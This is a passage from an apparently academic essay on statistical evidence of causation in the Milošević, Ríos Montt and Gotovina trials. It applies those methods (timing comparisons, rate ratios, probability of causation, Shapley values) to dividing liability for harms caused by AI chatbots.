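Judge Patrick Robinson raised the hardest problem on the first day: he could see how the method helped with broad patterns, but the court had to decide what had caused particular movements of people from particular places. Where bombing came after people had left, he thought it unremarkable to conclude that the bombing was not the cause. The judges needed help with places where NATO, the KLA and Yugoslav forces had all been active before people left, and the table could not provide it. The regression could show that NATO and KLA activity explained little of the pattern across a region, but not why the people of one village had left.

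Ball returned in May 2003 to correct the report (ICTY 2003). The team had added air strikes from May and June 1999, removed 17 confidential records that it should not have received, and fixed an error in how it had chosen some of the models. The graphs hardly changed. In the new regression, more air strikes were associated with fewer killings, which made NATO an even less likely cause. Milošević died in March 2006, before the end of the trial, so the judges never ruled on the charges or the statistics.

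### The trial of Milutinović and five others

Ball testified again in the trial of former Serbian president Milan Milutinović and five other political, military and police officials. The trial began in July 2006. A defence lawyer summed up Ball's report as "garbage in, garbage out", according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal.

The defence hired its own statistician, Eric Fruits. SENSE reports that he found no support for any of Ball's key findings and considered the data on the activities of NATO, the KLA and the Yugoslav forces invalid. Ball and colleagues had written that bad weather sharply reduced NATO's attacks between 2 and 4 April, while the numbers of people killed and fleeing were near their peak. In the ICTY transcript for 24 April 2008, Fruits disagrees that there were relatively few strikes on those days.

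If he was right, one of the study's arguments against the NATO explanation fails, but the evidence from the ceasefire is unaffected. His broader criticism is more serious, because poor activity data would weaken both the table and the regression. But even if the data were too poor to rule out NATO or the KLA as the cause, that would not show that either was the cause.

In February 2009 the judges found that a broad campaign of violence against Kosovo's Albanian civilians had caused at least 700,000 of them to leave. This agrees with the study's third explanation. But the judges had heard 235 witnesses and admitted more than 4,300 exhibits, according to the summary they read in court, published by the ICTY, so their finding does not by itself show that they endorsed the statistics.

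The judges convicted five of the defendants and acquitted Milutinović. They found that Milošević had exercised actual command of the Yugoslav army and that Milutinović had little real control over it. The court needed evidence about the chain of command to establish this, because the waves of killing would have had the same dates and places whichever official had given the orders.

### The same test for an AI harm

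Comparing Kosovo's municipalities was useful because the fighting reached them at different times. Companies often adopt a new version of an AI system at different times, so investigators could make a similar comparison. Ball and colleagues did not consider AI, and the following case is invented.

Ten airlines run chatbots on the same language model, and customers begin to receive false promises of refunds. Six airlines adopt a new version of the model on 3 March, and the other four adopt it on 17 March. On 10 March somebody publishes a trick for making chatbots promise refunds. On 12 March one of the first six airlines rewrites its chatbot's instructions. The problem could therefore come from the developer, the users or that airline.

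| When and where the false promises begin | Explanation that fits | Explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March at six airlines, 17 March at the other four | The new version | The trick, which nobody had published by 3 March |
| 10 March at all ten | The trick | The new version, which four airlines did not yet have |
| 12 March at one airline | That airline's new instructions | The new version or the trick alone, since nine airlines had no problem |

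The developer could also run a test like the Easter ceasefire by withdrawing the new version while the airlines changed nothing. If the false promises stopped, that would be strong evidence that the new version had caused them. The evidence would be stronger if the developer withdrew it from only five airlines, chosen at random, and the promises stopped there but continued at the other five.

To make these comparisons, an investigator would need:

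- the date of each false promise, not the date of the news report about it
- the version of the model that each airline was using on each day
- the dates on which each airline changed its instructions, filters or connected software
- the dates on which tricks and other forms of misuse began to spread
- the number of conversations each day, since a busier chatbot will make more mistakes even if nothing else changes

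The public incident databases contain little of this, and Allmendinger and colleagues measured delays in their dates that are far too long for a comparison over days. The companies' own logs would be much better, and the duty to preserve data that Kara proposes would help investigators obtain them. But the logs would need an independent check, because a company could clear itself by leaving out an update, much as a missing air strike would have helped clear NATO.

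If a developer updates its model every few days, an update will come shortly before almost every harm, like the sunrise in Ball's example, so the timing will be little evidence that the update caused the harm. The investigator would then have to rely on airlines that had skipped or delayed some of the updates.

AI investigators can often run the system again, a great advantage over investigators of the Kosovo conflict, who could not replay April 1999 without the air strikes. In the third row of the table, the airline's new instructions may have caused false promises only in combination with the new version of the model. If the developer has kept the old version, an investigator can test each version of the model with both the old and new instructions, putting the same customers' questions to all four combinations several times because the answers vary. If only the new model with the new instructions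 produces false promises, both changes were causes.

Comparing dates also favours parties whose conduct did not change. Suppose that none of the ten airlines had ever checked its chatbot's answers against its refund policy. That failure would have been present before, during and after the period of false promises, so it would not match any rise or fall in their number. Yet such checks might have stopped the promises from reaching any customers. An investigator who looked only at timing would blame the developer for its update and overlook the airlines' part in the harm.

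## From a pattern of harm to a named defendant: Guatemala and Croatia

The Kosovo statistics could help to show which armed force had driven people out, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit individuals. In two other trials, a pattern of violence was part of the case against a particular commander. Guatemalan prosecutors used killing rates as evidence against Efraín Ríos Montt, a former military ruler. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied partly on where shells had landed when they convicted Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. Higher courts overturned both convictions, but the pattern was decisive only in Gotovina's appeal.

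### Killing rates in the Ixil region

Ríos Montt took power in a coup in March 1982 and ruled for 17 months, during the bloodiest period of Guatemala's 36-year civil war. The army was fighting left-wing guerrillas in the highlands, where it destroyed many villages of the Ixil, a Maya people. Prosecutors charged Ríos Montt with genocide and crimes against humanity over the deaths of 1,771 Ixil and the displacement of 29,000, as MacLean recounts in *Judging a Dictator*. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so the prosecutors had to prove more than a large number of killings.

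Patrick Ball, who testified against Milošević, compared killing rates for Guatemala's truth commission in the 1990s. He found that Maya people were killed at five to seven times the rate of their non-Maya neighbours, and the commission concluded that the state had committed acts of genocide. In 2011 Guatemala's attorney general asked him to update the work, as he and his colleague Megan Price explain in *The Statistics of Genocide*, published in CHANCE.

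For his expert report, *Una Comparación de las Tasas de Mortalidad de Indígenas y no Indígenas*, Ball (2013) combined lists of victims from a human rights research centre, a Catholic Church project, the truth commission and the government's reparations programme. After matching, the lists contained 5,994 people killed in the three Ixil municipalities of Chajul, Cotzal and Nebaj over the whole war. Of these, 1,530 were killed between April 1982 and July 1983, almost the whole of Ríos Montt's rule. Two-thirds of the 1,530 were only on the reparations list.

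The lists might have covered indigenous victims better than non-indigenous ones, so Ball made a separate multiple systems estimate for each group. He then divided each total by the group's population in the 1981 census.

| | Indigenous | Non-indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number killed by the army | 2,150 | 41 |
| 95% interval | 2,000–2,320 | 32–54 |
| Population in 1981 | 38,902 | 5,882 |
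| Share of the population killed | 5.5% | 0.7% |

The army killed about 52 times as many indigenous people as non-indigenous people, but there were 6.6 times as many indigenous people in the region. Adjusted for population, the army killed indigenous people at about eight times the rate of non-indigenous people. This ratio would be 5.6 even at the ends of the two intervals that make it smallest.

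Ball also tested two possible errors in the data. If the census had undercounted indigenous people by 20%, and nobody else, the ratio would fall to 6.6. To allow for false records, he discarded up to half of those that came from only one source, and the difference between the groups remained large. In HRDAG's *Historic verdict in Guatemala* (2013), he calls his indigenous total a conservative lower bound and the non-indigenous one less conservative, so the true ratio may have been higher. The totals leave out killings by the police, paramilitaries and the civil patrols that the army forced villagers to join.

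### What the rates could prove

If soldiers had killed people in the region regardless of ethnicity, the two rates should have been similar. The ratio is strong evidence against this, but weaker evidence of why the rates differed. According to International Justice Monitor's *Prosecution experts testify on psychological, cultural, statistical and gender issues*, the prosecutor asked Ball whether there had been a genocide. He replied that the figures were consistent with one but could not show intent.

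A defence witness, the former guerrilla Gustavo Porras, accepted that there had been atrocities but thought the motive was political and military, because the army believed that the Ixil supported the guerrillas. An army that killed suspected guerrilla supporters in Ixil villages would also have produced a high ratio, so the statistics cannot distinguish his account from the prosecution's. The judges relied instead on military documents, and found that the army had classified all Ixil as guerrilla supporters in its plans, so in practice being Ixil was enough to be suspected.

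The defence lawyers asked Ball few questions. One lawyer asked how he knew that the army had committed the killings, and Ball said that witnesses had identified it. That was true of most records, but 1,005 of the 5,994 (17%) named no perpetrator. For these, Ball had imputed "army" or "not army" from records with the same source, municipality and year. He did not use the victim's ethnicity, so the imputation is unlikely to have created the difference between the two groups.

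In his closing argument, Ríos Montt's lawyer objected that scientific evidence could not identify the person responsible for any death. He was right, but the prosecutors had other evidence of who was responsible. The main defence was that regional commanders had run operations on their own authority, and Ríos Montt told the court that nobody blames the interior minister when policemen commit a robbery.

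The defence could have put more weight on the dates. Ball testified that between 1979 and 1986 the army killed 18.3% of the region's indigenous people and 3.2% of the others. Without the 16 months in the indictment, the figures are 12.8% and 2.5%, a ratio of about five. Most of the killing therefore happened outside those months, largely under other rulers, and it still fell disproportionately on indigenous people. The monthly rate was about twice as high under Ríos Montt, which is consistent with him making matters worse. But the pattern existed before and after his rule, so the prosecutors needed evidence of what he had personally ordered or allowed.

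### The conviction and its annulment

Much of that evidence came from the army's own plans. The president was on the distribution list of the main plan, Victoria 82, and commanders had to report every fifteen days. The defence's military expert admitted under cross-examination that Ríos Montt had held all the top command posts and had ordered the plan. The prosecution's expert, a retired Peruvian general, said Ríos Montt could have changed the whole situation with one order. The court also watched a 1982 interview in which Ríos Montt asked what he was doing there if he could not control the army.

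The judges inferred intent from the plans and from the way soldiers killed inhabitants, burned houses and destroyed crops in one village after another. They used Ball's work for narrower purposes. In the passages that MacLean translates, they cite the 5.5% as a measure of the group's partial destruction and don't mention the ratio, although MacLean's summary says they also took the disproportion into account. More than 90 survivors had testified, and in another passage, which CHANCE quotes, the judges wrote that Ball's report "confirms, in numerical form, what the victims said".

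On 10 May 2013 the court convicted Ríos Montt of both crimes and sentenced him to 80 years in prison. It acquitted his co-defendant, the former intelligence chief José Mauricio Rodríguez Sánchez. The judges accepted that he had helped draw up the plans but found that he had no authority to give orders in the field. The same killing rates applied to both men's cases, so they could not explain the different verdicts.

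Ten days later, Guatemala's Constitutional Court annulled the conviction on procedural grounds, by three votes to two. The trial judges had expelled Ríos Montt's new lawyer on the opening day. The Constitutional Court held that they should have suspended the trial until higher courts had dealt with the resulting challenge. It sent the case back to the stage it had reached on 19 April, a week after Ball's testimony, and made no finding against the statistics.

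Ball presented his results again at a retrial on 2 March 2018, but Ríos Montt died the following month and the court closed the case against him, as HRDAG (2018) reports. No higher court decided whether the evidence was enough to convict him.

### The 200-metre rule

In August 1995 the Croatian army recaptured the Krajina region from Serb forces in an offensive called Operation Storm. Gotovina commanded the southern part of the offensive. In 2011 the trial judges found that he and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, had joined a plan to permanently remove the region's Serb civilians by force. They concluded that the plan relied mainly on the unlawful shelling of four towns (Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac), from which at least 20,000 people fled. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Markač to 18.

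Shelling a town can be lawful, because the town may contain military targets. The trial judges therefore examined where each known shell had landed. They assumed that the gunners had aimed at a legitimate target if the shell landed within 200 metres of it, and treated any shell that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

Three witnesses had spoken about accuracy. The appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), sets out what they said.

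| Witness | Weapon and distance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m from internal factors, plus 18–60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70–75 m in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, UN chief of staff in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m is acceptable |

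None of them suggested 200 metres. The trial judges rejected Leslie's figure partly because he had not testified as an artillery expert, but they did not explain how they had reached their own. The prosecution said on appeal that the judges had allowed generously for everything that could make a shell miss. That would have been a sensible way to choose a limit, but the judgment did not give it as the reason.

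All five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges were wrong to adopt a figure with no link to the evidence. The trial judges had also applied the same figure to every town and weapon, although they accepted that accuracy falls with distance. The guns that shelled Knin were up to eight kilometres farther from their targets than those that shelled Benkovac. For Obrovac, the trial judges had made no finding about which weapons the army used or how far away they were.

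The choice of distance made a large difference. Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre limit, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The lawyers also argued that shells could have landed far from known targets because of negligence, faulty ammunition or lawful targets that the court had not identified.

### How far a shell can miss

A better-founded limit would have started from how widely shells scatter when gunners aim at one point. In a simple model, the errors in the two directions are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, σ. The chance that a shell lands more than *r* metres from its target is then:

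*P*(distance > *r*) = e^(−*r*² / 2σ²)

The table applies this formula to 900 shells, all aimed at lawful targets. The values of σ are invented.

| σ | Shells beyond 200 m | Shells beyond 300 m | Shells beyond 400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 26 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 m | 122 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| 150 m | 370 | 122 | 26 |

At least 900 projectiles fell on Knin in a day and a half, and at least 50 landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target, according to SENSE's account of the dissents, *Minority Criticizes Majority*. If σ was 100 metres or less, inaccuracy can't explain 50 projectiles landing that far away. If σ was 150 metres, 50 would not be surprising, although a miss of more than 600 metres would still be very unlikely.

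The model is too simple for a real case. Rocket launchers scatter more widely than guns, and a gunner who misjudges the wind will miss in the same direction with every shell. Still, a calculation of this kind would have shown the judges which technical facts they needed. It would also have shown that even an accurate lawful attack could leave some shells beyond 200 metres.

### The acquittal and the dissents

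Three of the five appeal judges concluded that without a reliable margin of error they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. They thought gunners might have aimed the most distant shells at moving vehicles, since Serb tanks and trucks had passed through Knin and a shell had hit a police car. They held that the remaining evidence did not prove an unlawful attack beyond reasonable doubt, so they also rejected the finding of a criminal plan. They acquitted both men in November 2012.

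In the dissent that Voudouri reproduces in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, Judge Carmel Agius replied that no evidence established that the Croatian gunners had observers who could see into Knin. He also asked how an army accurate enough to hit a moving car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. His point about observers is stronger, because a single hit among 900 shells could have been luck.

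The other dissenter, Judge Fausto Pocar, asked whether the majority thought the correct limit was 400 metres, 100 metres or zero. He believed that judges who reject a legal standard must replace it before they review the evidence. The majority would have struggled to set a new one, because the court had received no detailed evidence on wind, temperature and the other factors that affect accuracy. But by naming no limit, they left future courts without guidance on when distance from a target counts as evidence.

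The dissenters also thought the majority was wrong to consider each piece of evidence in isolation. Gotovina had ordered his artillery to put the four towns "under artillery fire". At a meeting to plan the offensive, he had said his forces could destroy Knin in a few hours. The majority thought the order could refer to military targets in the towns and the remark could describe what his forces were capable of. The news organisation IWPR reports that Agius called this approach "overly compartmentalised and narrow".

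This objection is serious, because several ambiguous facts can together make a strong case. But the trial judges themselves had treated much of this evidence as inconclusive without the 200-metre rule, and they had relied on the rule so heavily that the rest of their reasoning was hard to separate from it.

The majority also declined to convict the generals for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Both dissenters criticised this too, according to SENSE's *Must It Be "Explicit" When It Is "Obvious"?*. Such a conviction would not have had to depend on where the artillery was aimed, because soldiers also committed murder and plunder after the shelling.

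### Linking the pattern to a commander

The outcomes differed because the courts found gaps at different points between the pattern and the person.

| | Ríos Montt | Rodríguez Sánchez | Gotovina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Killing rate eight times higher for indigenous people | The same | Shells far from military targets |
| Control | Held the top command posts | Could not give orders in the field | Ordered the artillery fire |
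| Knowledge | Received the plans; commanders had to report regularly | Helped to draw up the plans | Attended the planning meeting and issued the order |
| Intent | Inferred from the plans and repeated massacres | Not established | Inferred largely from the shelling |
| Result | Convicted, then annulled on procedure | Acquitted | Convicted, then acquitted on appeal |

In Guatemala, survivors and exhumed graves had established that soldiers massacred civilians, which is a crime regardless of the statistics. The statistics added evidence of the scale of the killing and who the victims were. In Croatia, the pattern was needed to prove that a crime had taken place, and the judges then used it to interpret what Gotovina had said and ordered. An error of 100 metres could therefore change the verdict in Croatia, while a 20% error in the Guatemalan census would have made little difference.

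The criminal standard of proof made the Croatian case harder. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and when the evidence is circumstantial, guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion. The prosecution therefore had to exclude inaccurate guns and moving targets as explanations, while the defence only had to show that they were reasonable possibilities.

### A product with a high rate of harm

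A claimant might offer similar evidence against an AI company. Suppose that one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in eight of every 10,000 conversations, while competing chatbots do so in one. The ratio is again eight, but the comparison is sound only if the number of conversations is known for each product and bad advice is equally likely to be detected in each. The company might also answer that it sells mainly to hospitals, whose patients ask harder questions. This would be an alternative explanation for the high rate, as Porras's was for the killings in Guatemala. An expert could test this one by putting the same questions to every chatbot.

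The claimant's expert might then say that any rate above two in 10,000 shows a defect. A court should ask where that limit came from. If it came from tests of short conversations in English, it may be a poor guide to long conversations in Spanish, just as Konings's figures for one gun at 14.5 kilometres were a poor guide to other guns at 26. The expert should measure the rate for comparable products under the same conditions, and report how far the limit could move before the conclusion changed.

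Even a sound comparison would leave several facts for the court to establish:

- **Control.** Could the company have changed the chatbot's behaviour when the harm occurred? A hospital may have removed a safety filter or kept using an old version.
- **Knowledge.** Which complaints and test results did the company receive, when, and who read them? These records would serve the same purpose as the fortnightly reports in Guatemala.
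- **A feasible alternative.** Was there a change that would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, and was it available at the time? An investigator could replay the conversations with the proposed filter switched on, and check how many useful answers it also blocked.
- **The individual case.** Did the fault cause this patient's injury? The patient may have ignored the advice, or have already taken the wrong dose.

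The company's name and its high rate of harm do not answer any of these questions or show which executive was responsible. A prosecutor who charged the head of safety would need evidence of that person's authority, because someone who wrote a warning may have had no power to stop the product's release.

### Where civil law asks for less

Most claims over AI products are civil, and a civil claimant usually has less to prove than a prosecutor. The table shows the general position in common-law countries, though the details vary.

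| | Serious crime | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | More likely than not |
| State of mind | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness | None, but the defendant must have failed to take reasonable care | None |
| Feasible alternative | Not usually required | Helps to show what reasonable care involved | Many American states require one for a claim of defective design |

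The difference in the required state of mind may matter more than the standard of proof. In negligence, it is enough that a reasonable company would have discovered the danger, so a company cannot escape liability merely by failing to read the complaints it receives. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Rodríguez Sánchez was not convicted although he had helped draw up the plans, whereas a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it does not control how customers use the product.

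Criminal law does not always require intent either. Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes he knew or had reason to know about. This resembles negligence because it concerns a failure to act, but the prosecution still has to prove that the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.

Reducing the number of facts to prove can also make a claim much easier to establish. Suppose the evidence makes each of three points 70% likely: that the company controlled the chatbot, that it should have known of the danger, and that a feasible alternative existed. Each point meets the civil standard but not the criminal one. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 34% (0.7³). Civil courts generally consider each point separately, so the claim could still succeed. Under strict liability, the claimant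 would not need to prove that the company should have known of the danger, which would raise the combined chance to 49%.

The 200-metre rule would have failed under a lower standard of proof too, because a civil court also needs evidence for the figures it uses. The lower standard could have mattered more in judging the shells that landed 600 or 700 metres from any known target. The appeal judges needed only a reasonable doubt about what the gunners had been aiming at to acquit Gotovina, whereas a civil court would have had to decide whether the gunners were more likely to have been aiming at a moving vehicle than firing indiscriminately.

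## Rules for dividing one harm among several contributors

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take twice the correct dose of a medicine, and the overdose injures him. The developer had not tested the model on questions about doses, the pharmacy had switched off a filter that would have blocked the answer, and the patient had not read the label. A court could establish all these facts and still not know what percentage of the injury to assign to each party. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and judges have proposed rules that could help, but they often give different answers in the same case.

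### Why the "but for" test gives no shares

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In the pharmacy case, the patient would not have been injured if any one of the three parties had been careful. All three faults therefore pass the test, and each counts as a cause of 100% of the injury, which adds up to 300%.

The test has the opposite problem when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a refund that the airline does not offer. The model would have invented the refund anyway, but the airline had also given it an outdated policy page that promised one. Correcting just one of these faults would not have prevented the false promise, so neither passes the test. The shares add up to 0%, even though the customer was misled.

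The NESS test correctly counts both faults as causes, because each was a necessary part of its own sufficient set of conditions. But it doesn't give percentages either.

### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that also covers both cases. An analyst lists the relevant facts and writes equations for how each depends on the others. A fault is a cause if the harm would have depended on it after some change to the other facts. In the refund case, the false promise would have depended on the model's fault if the airline had updated its policy page, so the model's fault is a cause. The outdated page is also a cause, because the promise would have depended on it if the model had been corrected.

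The definition also requires that the imagined change does not produce the result by itself. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain this with two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the equations include whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. If they include only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. Whether Billy's throw counts as a cause therefore depends partly on how much detail the analyst includes.

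Chockler and Halpern extend the definition to measure a *degree of responsibility*. A fact's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before a given voter's vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

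The same calculation works for AI systems. Suppose a hospital sends out a chatbot's advice if at least two of three reviewers approve it, and some of the advice is harmful.

| How the harm arose | Faults that pass the "but for" test | Degree of responsibility of each fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults, all needed | All three | 1 | 3 |
| Two faults, either sufficient | None | 1/2 | 1 |
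| Two reviewers approved the advice | Both | 1 | 2 |
| All three reviewers approved it | None | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The totals differ because the degrees are not shares of a fixed amount. An analyst could divide each degree by the total, but in all four cases this would split the harm equally, as some researchers do when they count incidents. The degrees are more useful for showing how much backup a system had. A degree of 1 means that correcting that fault alone would have prevented the harm.

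Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. In the pharmacy case, patients often ignore labels, but pharmacies seldom switch off a safety filter. Many people would therefore call the switched-off filter the cause, although the injury depended equally on the ignored label.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, basing it on what a party believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his own shot would kill.

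A court may instead care about what a party should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero based on what the doctor believed, but high based on what the doctor would have known from reading the medical literature. A developer that never tested its model on questions about doses is in a similar position. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a party had out of their measure, so it is not a full account of moral blame.

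### The probability of causation

These definitions assume that the investigator knows how the harm came about. Sometimes the only evidence is that harm is more common among people who used a product. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients who consult a chatbot take a dangerous dose, compared with 20 of every 1,000 similar patients who don't. The risk ratio, RR, is 30/20 = 1.5. The *probability of causation*, the chance that a particular case would not have occurred without the exposure, is commonly calculated as:

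(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

Ten of the 30 cases, or one-third, are in excess of the number expected without the chatbot. But if every patient's probability is one-third, none of them can show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their injury, and the company would pay nothing for the ten injuries it caused. If 60 patients in every 1,000 had taken a dangerous dose, the risk ratio would be 3 and the probability two-thirds. All 60 could then win, including the 20 who would have taken a dangerous dose anyway.

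The dividing line is a risk ratio of 2. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports an argument for a stricter rule, which would also require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 2. That would protect companies from chance results, but it would defeat many valid claims when studies are small. A court could avoid the all-or-nothing result by awarding every patient one-third of their loss. The company would then pay the right total, although each patient would receive too much or too little.

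The formula also gives only a minimum. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) sets out the range for the probability of causation (PC) when the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise alike:

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, *P*(no harm if unexposed) / *P*(harm if exposed))

In the example, the lower limit is one-third and the upper limit is 1, because 0.98/0.03 is far above 1. The range is wide because the chatbot may have prevented some overdoses while causing others. If it prevented ten of the original 20 and caused 20 new ones, there would still be 30 cases, but it would have caused two-thirds of them. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a risk ratio below 2 does not show that the probability of causation is below 50%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, likewise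 treats the formula's result as a minimum that courts should weigh with the other evidence.

Another problem arises when an exposure brings forward a harm that would have happened anyway. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia, six of them in the last five years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the formula attributes six of the 24, or 25%, to it. Two very different histories fit these figures:

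- The radiation caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six soldiers and did not affect the others. It contributed to 25% of the cases.
- The radiation made leukaemia develop five years early in everyone who was going to get it. The last six cases would otherwise have come after the 20 years ended, so there are still six excess cases. But the radiation contributed to all 24, or 100%.

Even a perfect comparison group could not show which history was true, because there would have been 18 cases without the radiation under either one. The distinction matters in law because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count something as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. A trading chatbot might bankrupt customers in March who would have bankrupted themselves by December. A study that compared bankruptcies over the whole year would find no effect.

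One party's share can also depend on how other parties behave. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as components that produce an effect only in combination, so the apparent strength of one depends on how common the others are. Suppose two in every 1,000 patients take a dangerous dose regardless of the chatbot. A fault in the model harms another ten per 1,000 at pharmacies that don't check its answers, and nobody at pharmacies that do.

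| Patients whose pharmacy does not check | Harms per 1,000 patients with the fault | Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 7 | 3.5 | 71% |

The developer's fault is the same in both rows, so one figure is higher only because the pharmacies were careless. The formula does not divide the extra harms between the developer and the pharmacies, because each of those harms required both the fault and a missing check.

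### Paying by market share

A claimant may know which type of product injured her without knowing who made it. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer or precancerous growths many years later. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had sold the drug, all using the same formula.

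The court had faced a simpler version of the problem in *Summers v. Tice* in 1948. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards the claimant, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the shot was not his. That rule was harder to justify for DES, because only five companies were involved in Sindell's appeal and the actual manufacturer might not have been among them.

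The judges voted four to three to let the case proceed under a new rule. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills. One had already done so by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. The majority thought negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim. It added that manufacturers could insure against the risk and that liability would encourage them to make safer products.

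In his dissent, Justice Frank Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the claimant's injury. He was right about individual cases, since there is a 70% chance that a company with 30% of the market did not make a particular woman's pills. The majority argued that each company would pay roughly the right amount overall. If 1,000 women have equal claims, paying 30% of each claim costs the company as much as fully compensating the 300 women its pills injured. Richardson's other objection, that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share, is harder to answer.

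The defence works only if the products are equally dangerous. That assumption was reasonable for a drug with one formula, but voice-cloning tools, for example, have very different safeguards. The defence would better suit a fraud committed with a model that several companies host in identical form. A court could divide the loss by how much each company's customers had used the model. But fraudsters can also run such models on their own computers, so the hosting companies would pay for frauds in which they had no part unless the court left some of the loss uncompensated.

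Market-share liability is meant for cases where the culprit is unknown, so it would not help in the pharmacy case, where everyone knows who the parties are and the injury depended on all of them.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group produces together. Applied to a harm, the rule assigns each party the amount its carelessness adds to the chance of harm, averaged over every order in which the parties could have become careless. The average is needed because that amount depends on who was already careless.

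Suppose tests of a chatbot like the pharmacy's give the following results, and there is no risk if everyone is careful.

| Who is careless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.1 |
| Deployer only | 0 |
| User only | 0.1 |
| Developer and deployer | 0.3 |
| Developer and user | 0.4 |
| Deployer and user | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The "but for" test compares the last row with the rows in which one party is careful. Care by the developer would have lowered the chance of harm by 0.7, care by the deployer by 0.5 and care by the user by 0.6. These reductions add up to 1.8, twice the 0.9 risk to be divided.

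The Shapley value is calculated over all six possible orders of the three parties. In the order developer, deployer, user, the developer adds 0.1 to the chance of harm, the deployer adds 0.2 by raising it from 0.1 to 0.3, and the user adds 0.6 by raising it from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Order | Developer adds | Deployer adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Developer, user, deployer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
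| Deployer, developer, user | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Deployer, user, developer | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| User, developer, deployer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| User, deployer, developer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.217 | 0.317 |
| Share of 0.9 | 40.7% | 24.1% | 35.2% |

The deployer has a sizeable share even though its carelessness is harmless by itself, because it makes the others' carelessness much more dangerous. In symbols, let *v*(*S*) be the chance of harm when the parties in group *S* are careless, and let *n* be the number of parties. Party *i*'s value is:

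φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in it.

The Shapley value solves both problems with the "but for" test. Each fault gets one-third of the responsibility if all three were needed, and half if either of two was sufficient. The shares always add up to the total, parties whose conduct has identical effects get equal shares, and a party that never makes a difference gets nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also allows values for separate problems to be added. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses it to divide a group's blame among its members for similar reasons.

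Averaging over the orders is a choice, and one could instead use only the order in which the parties acted. The developer usually comes first and the user last, so the shares in the top row of the table would apply: 11% to the developer, 22% to the deployer and 67% to the user. But this would hold the user responsible for all the danger the other two had created, repeating the tendency, seen after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, to put most of the blame on the person closest to the accident.

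### Objections to the Shapley shares
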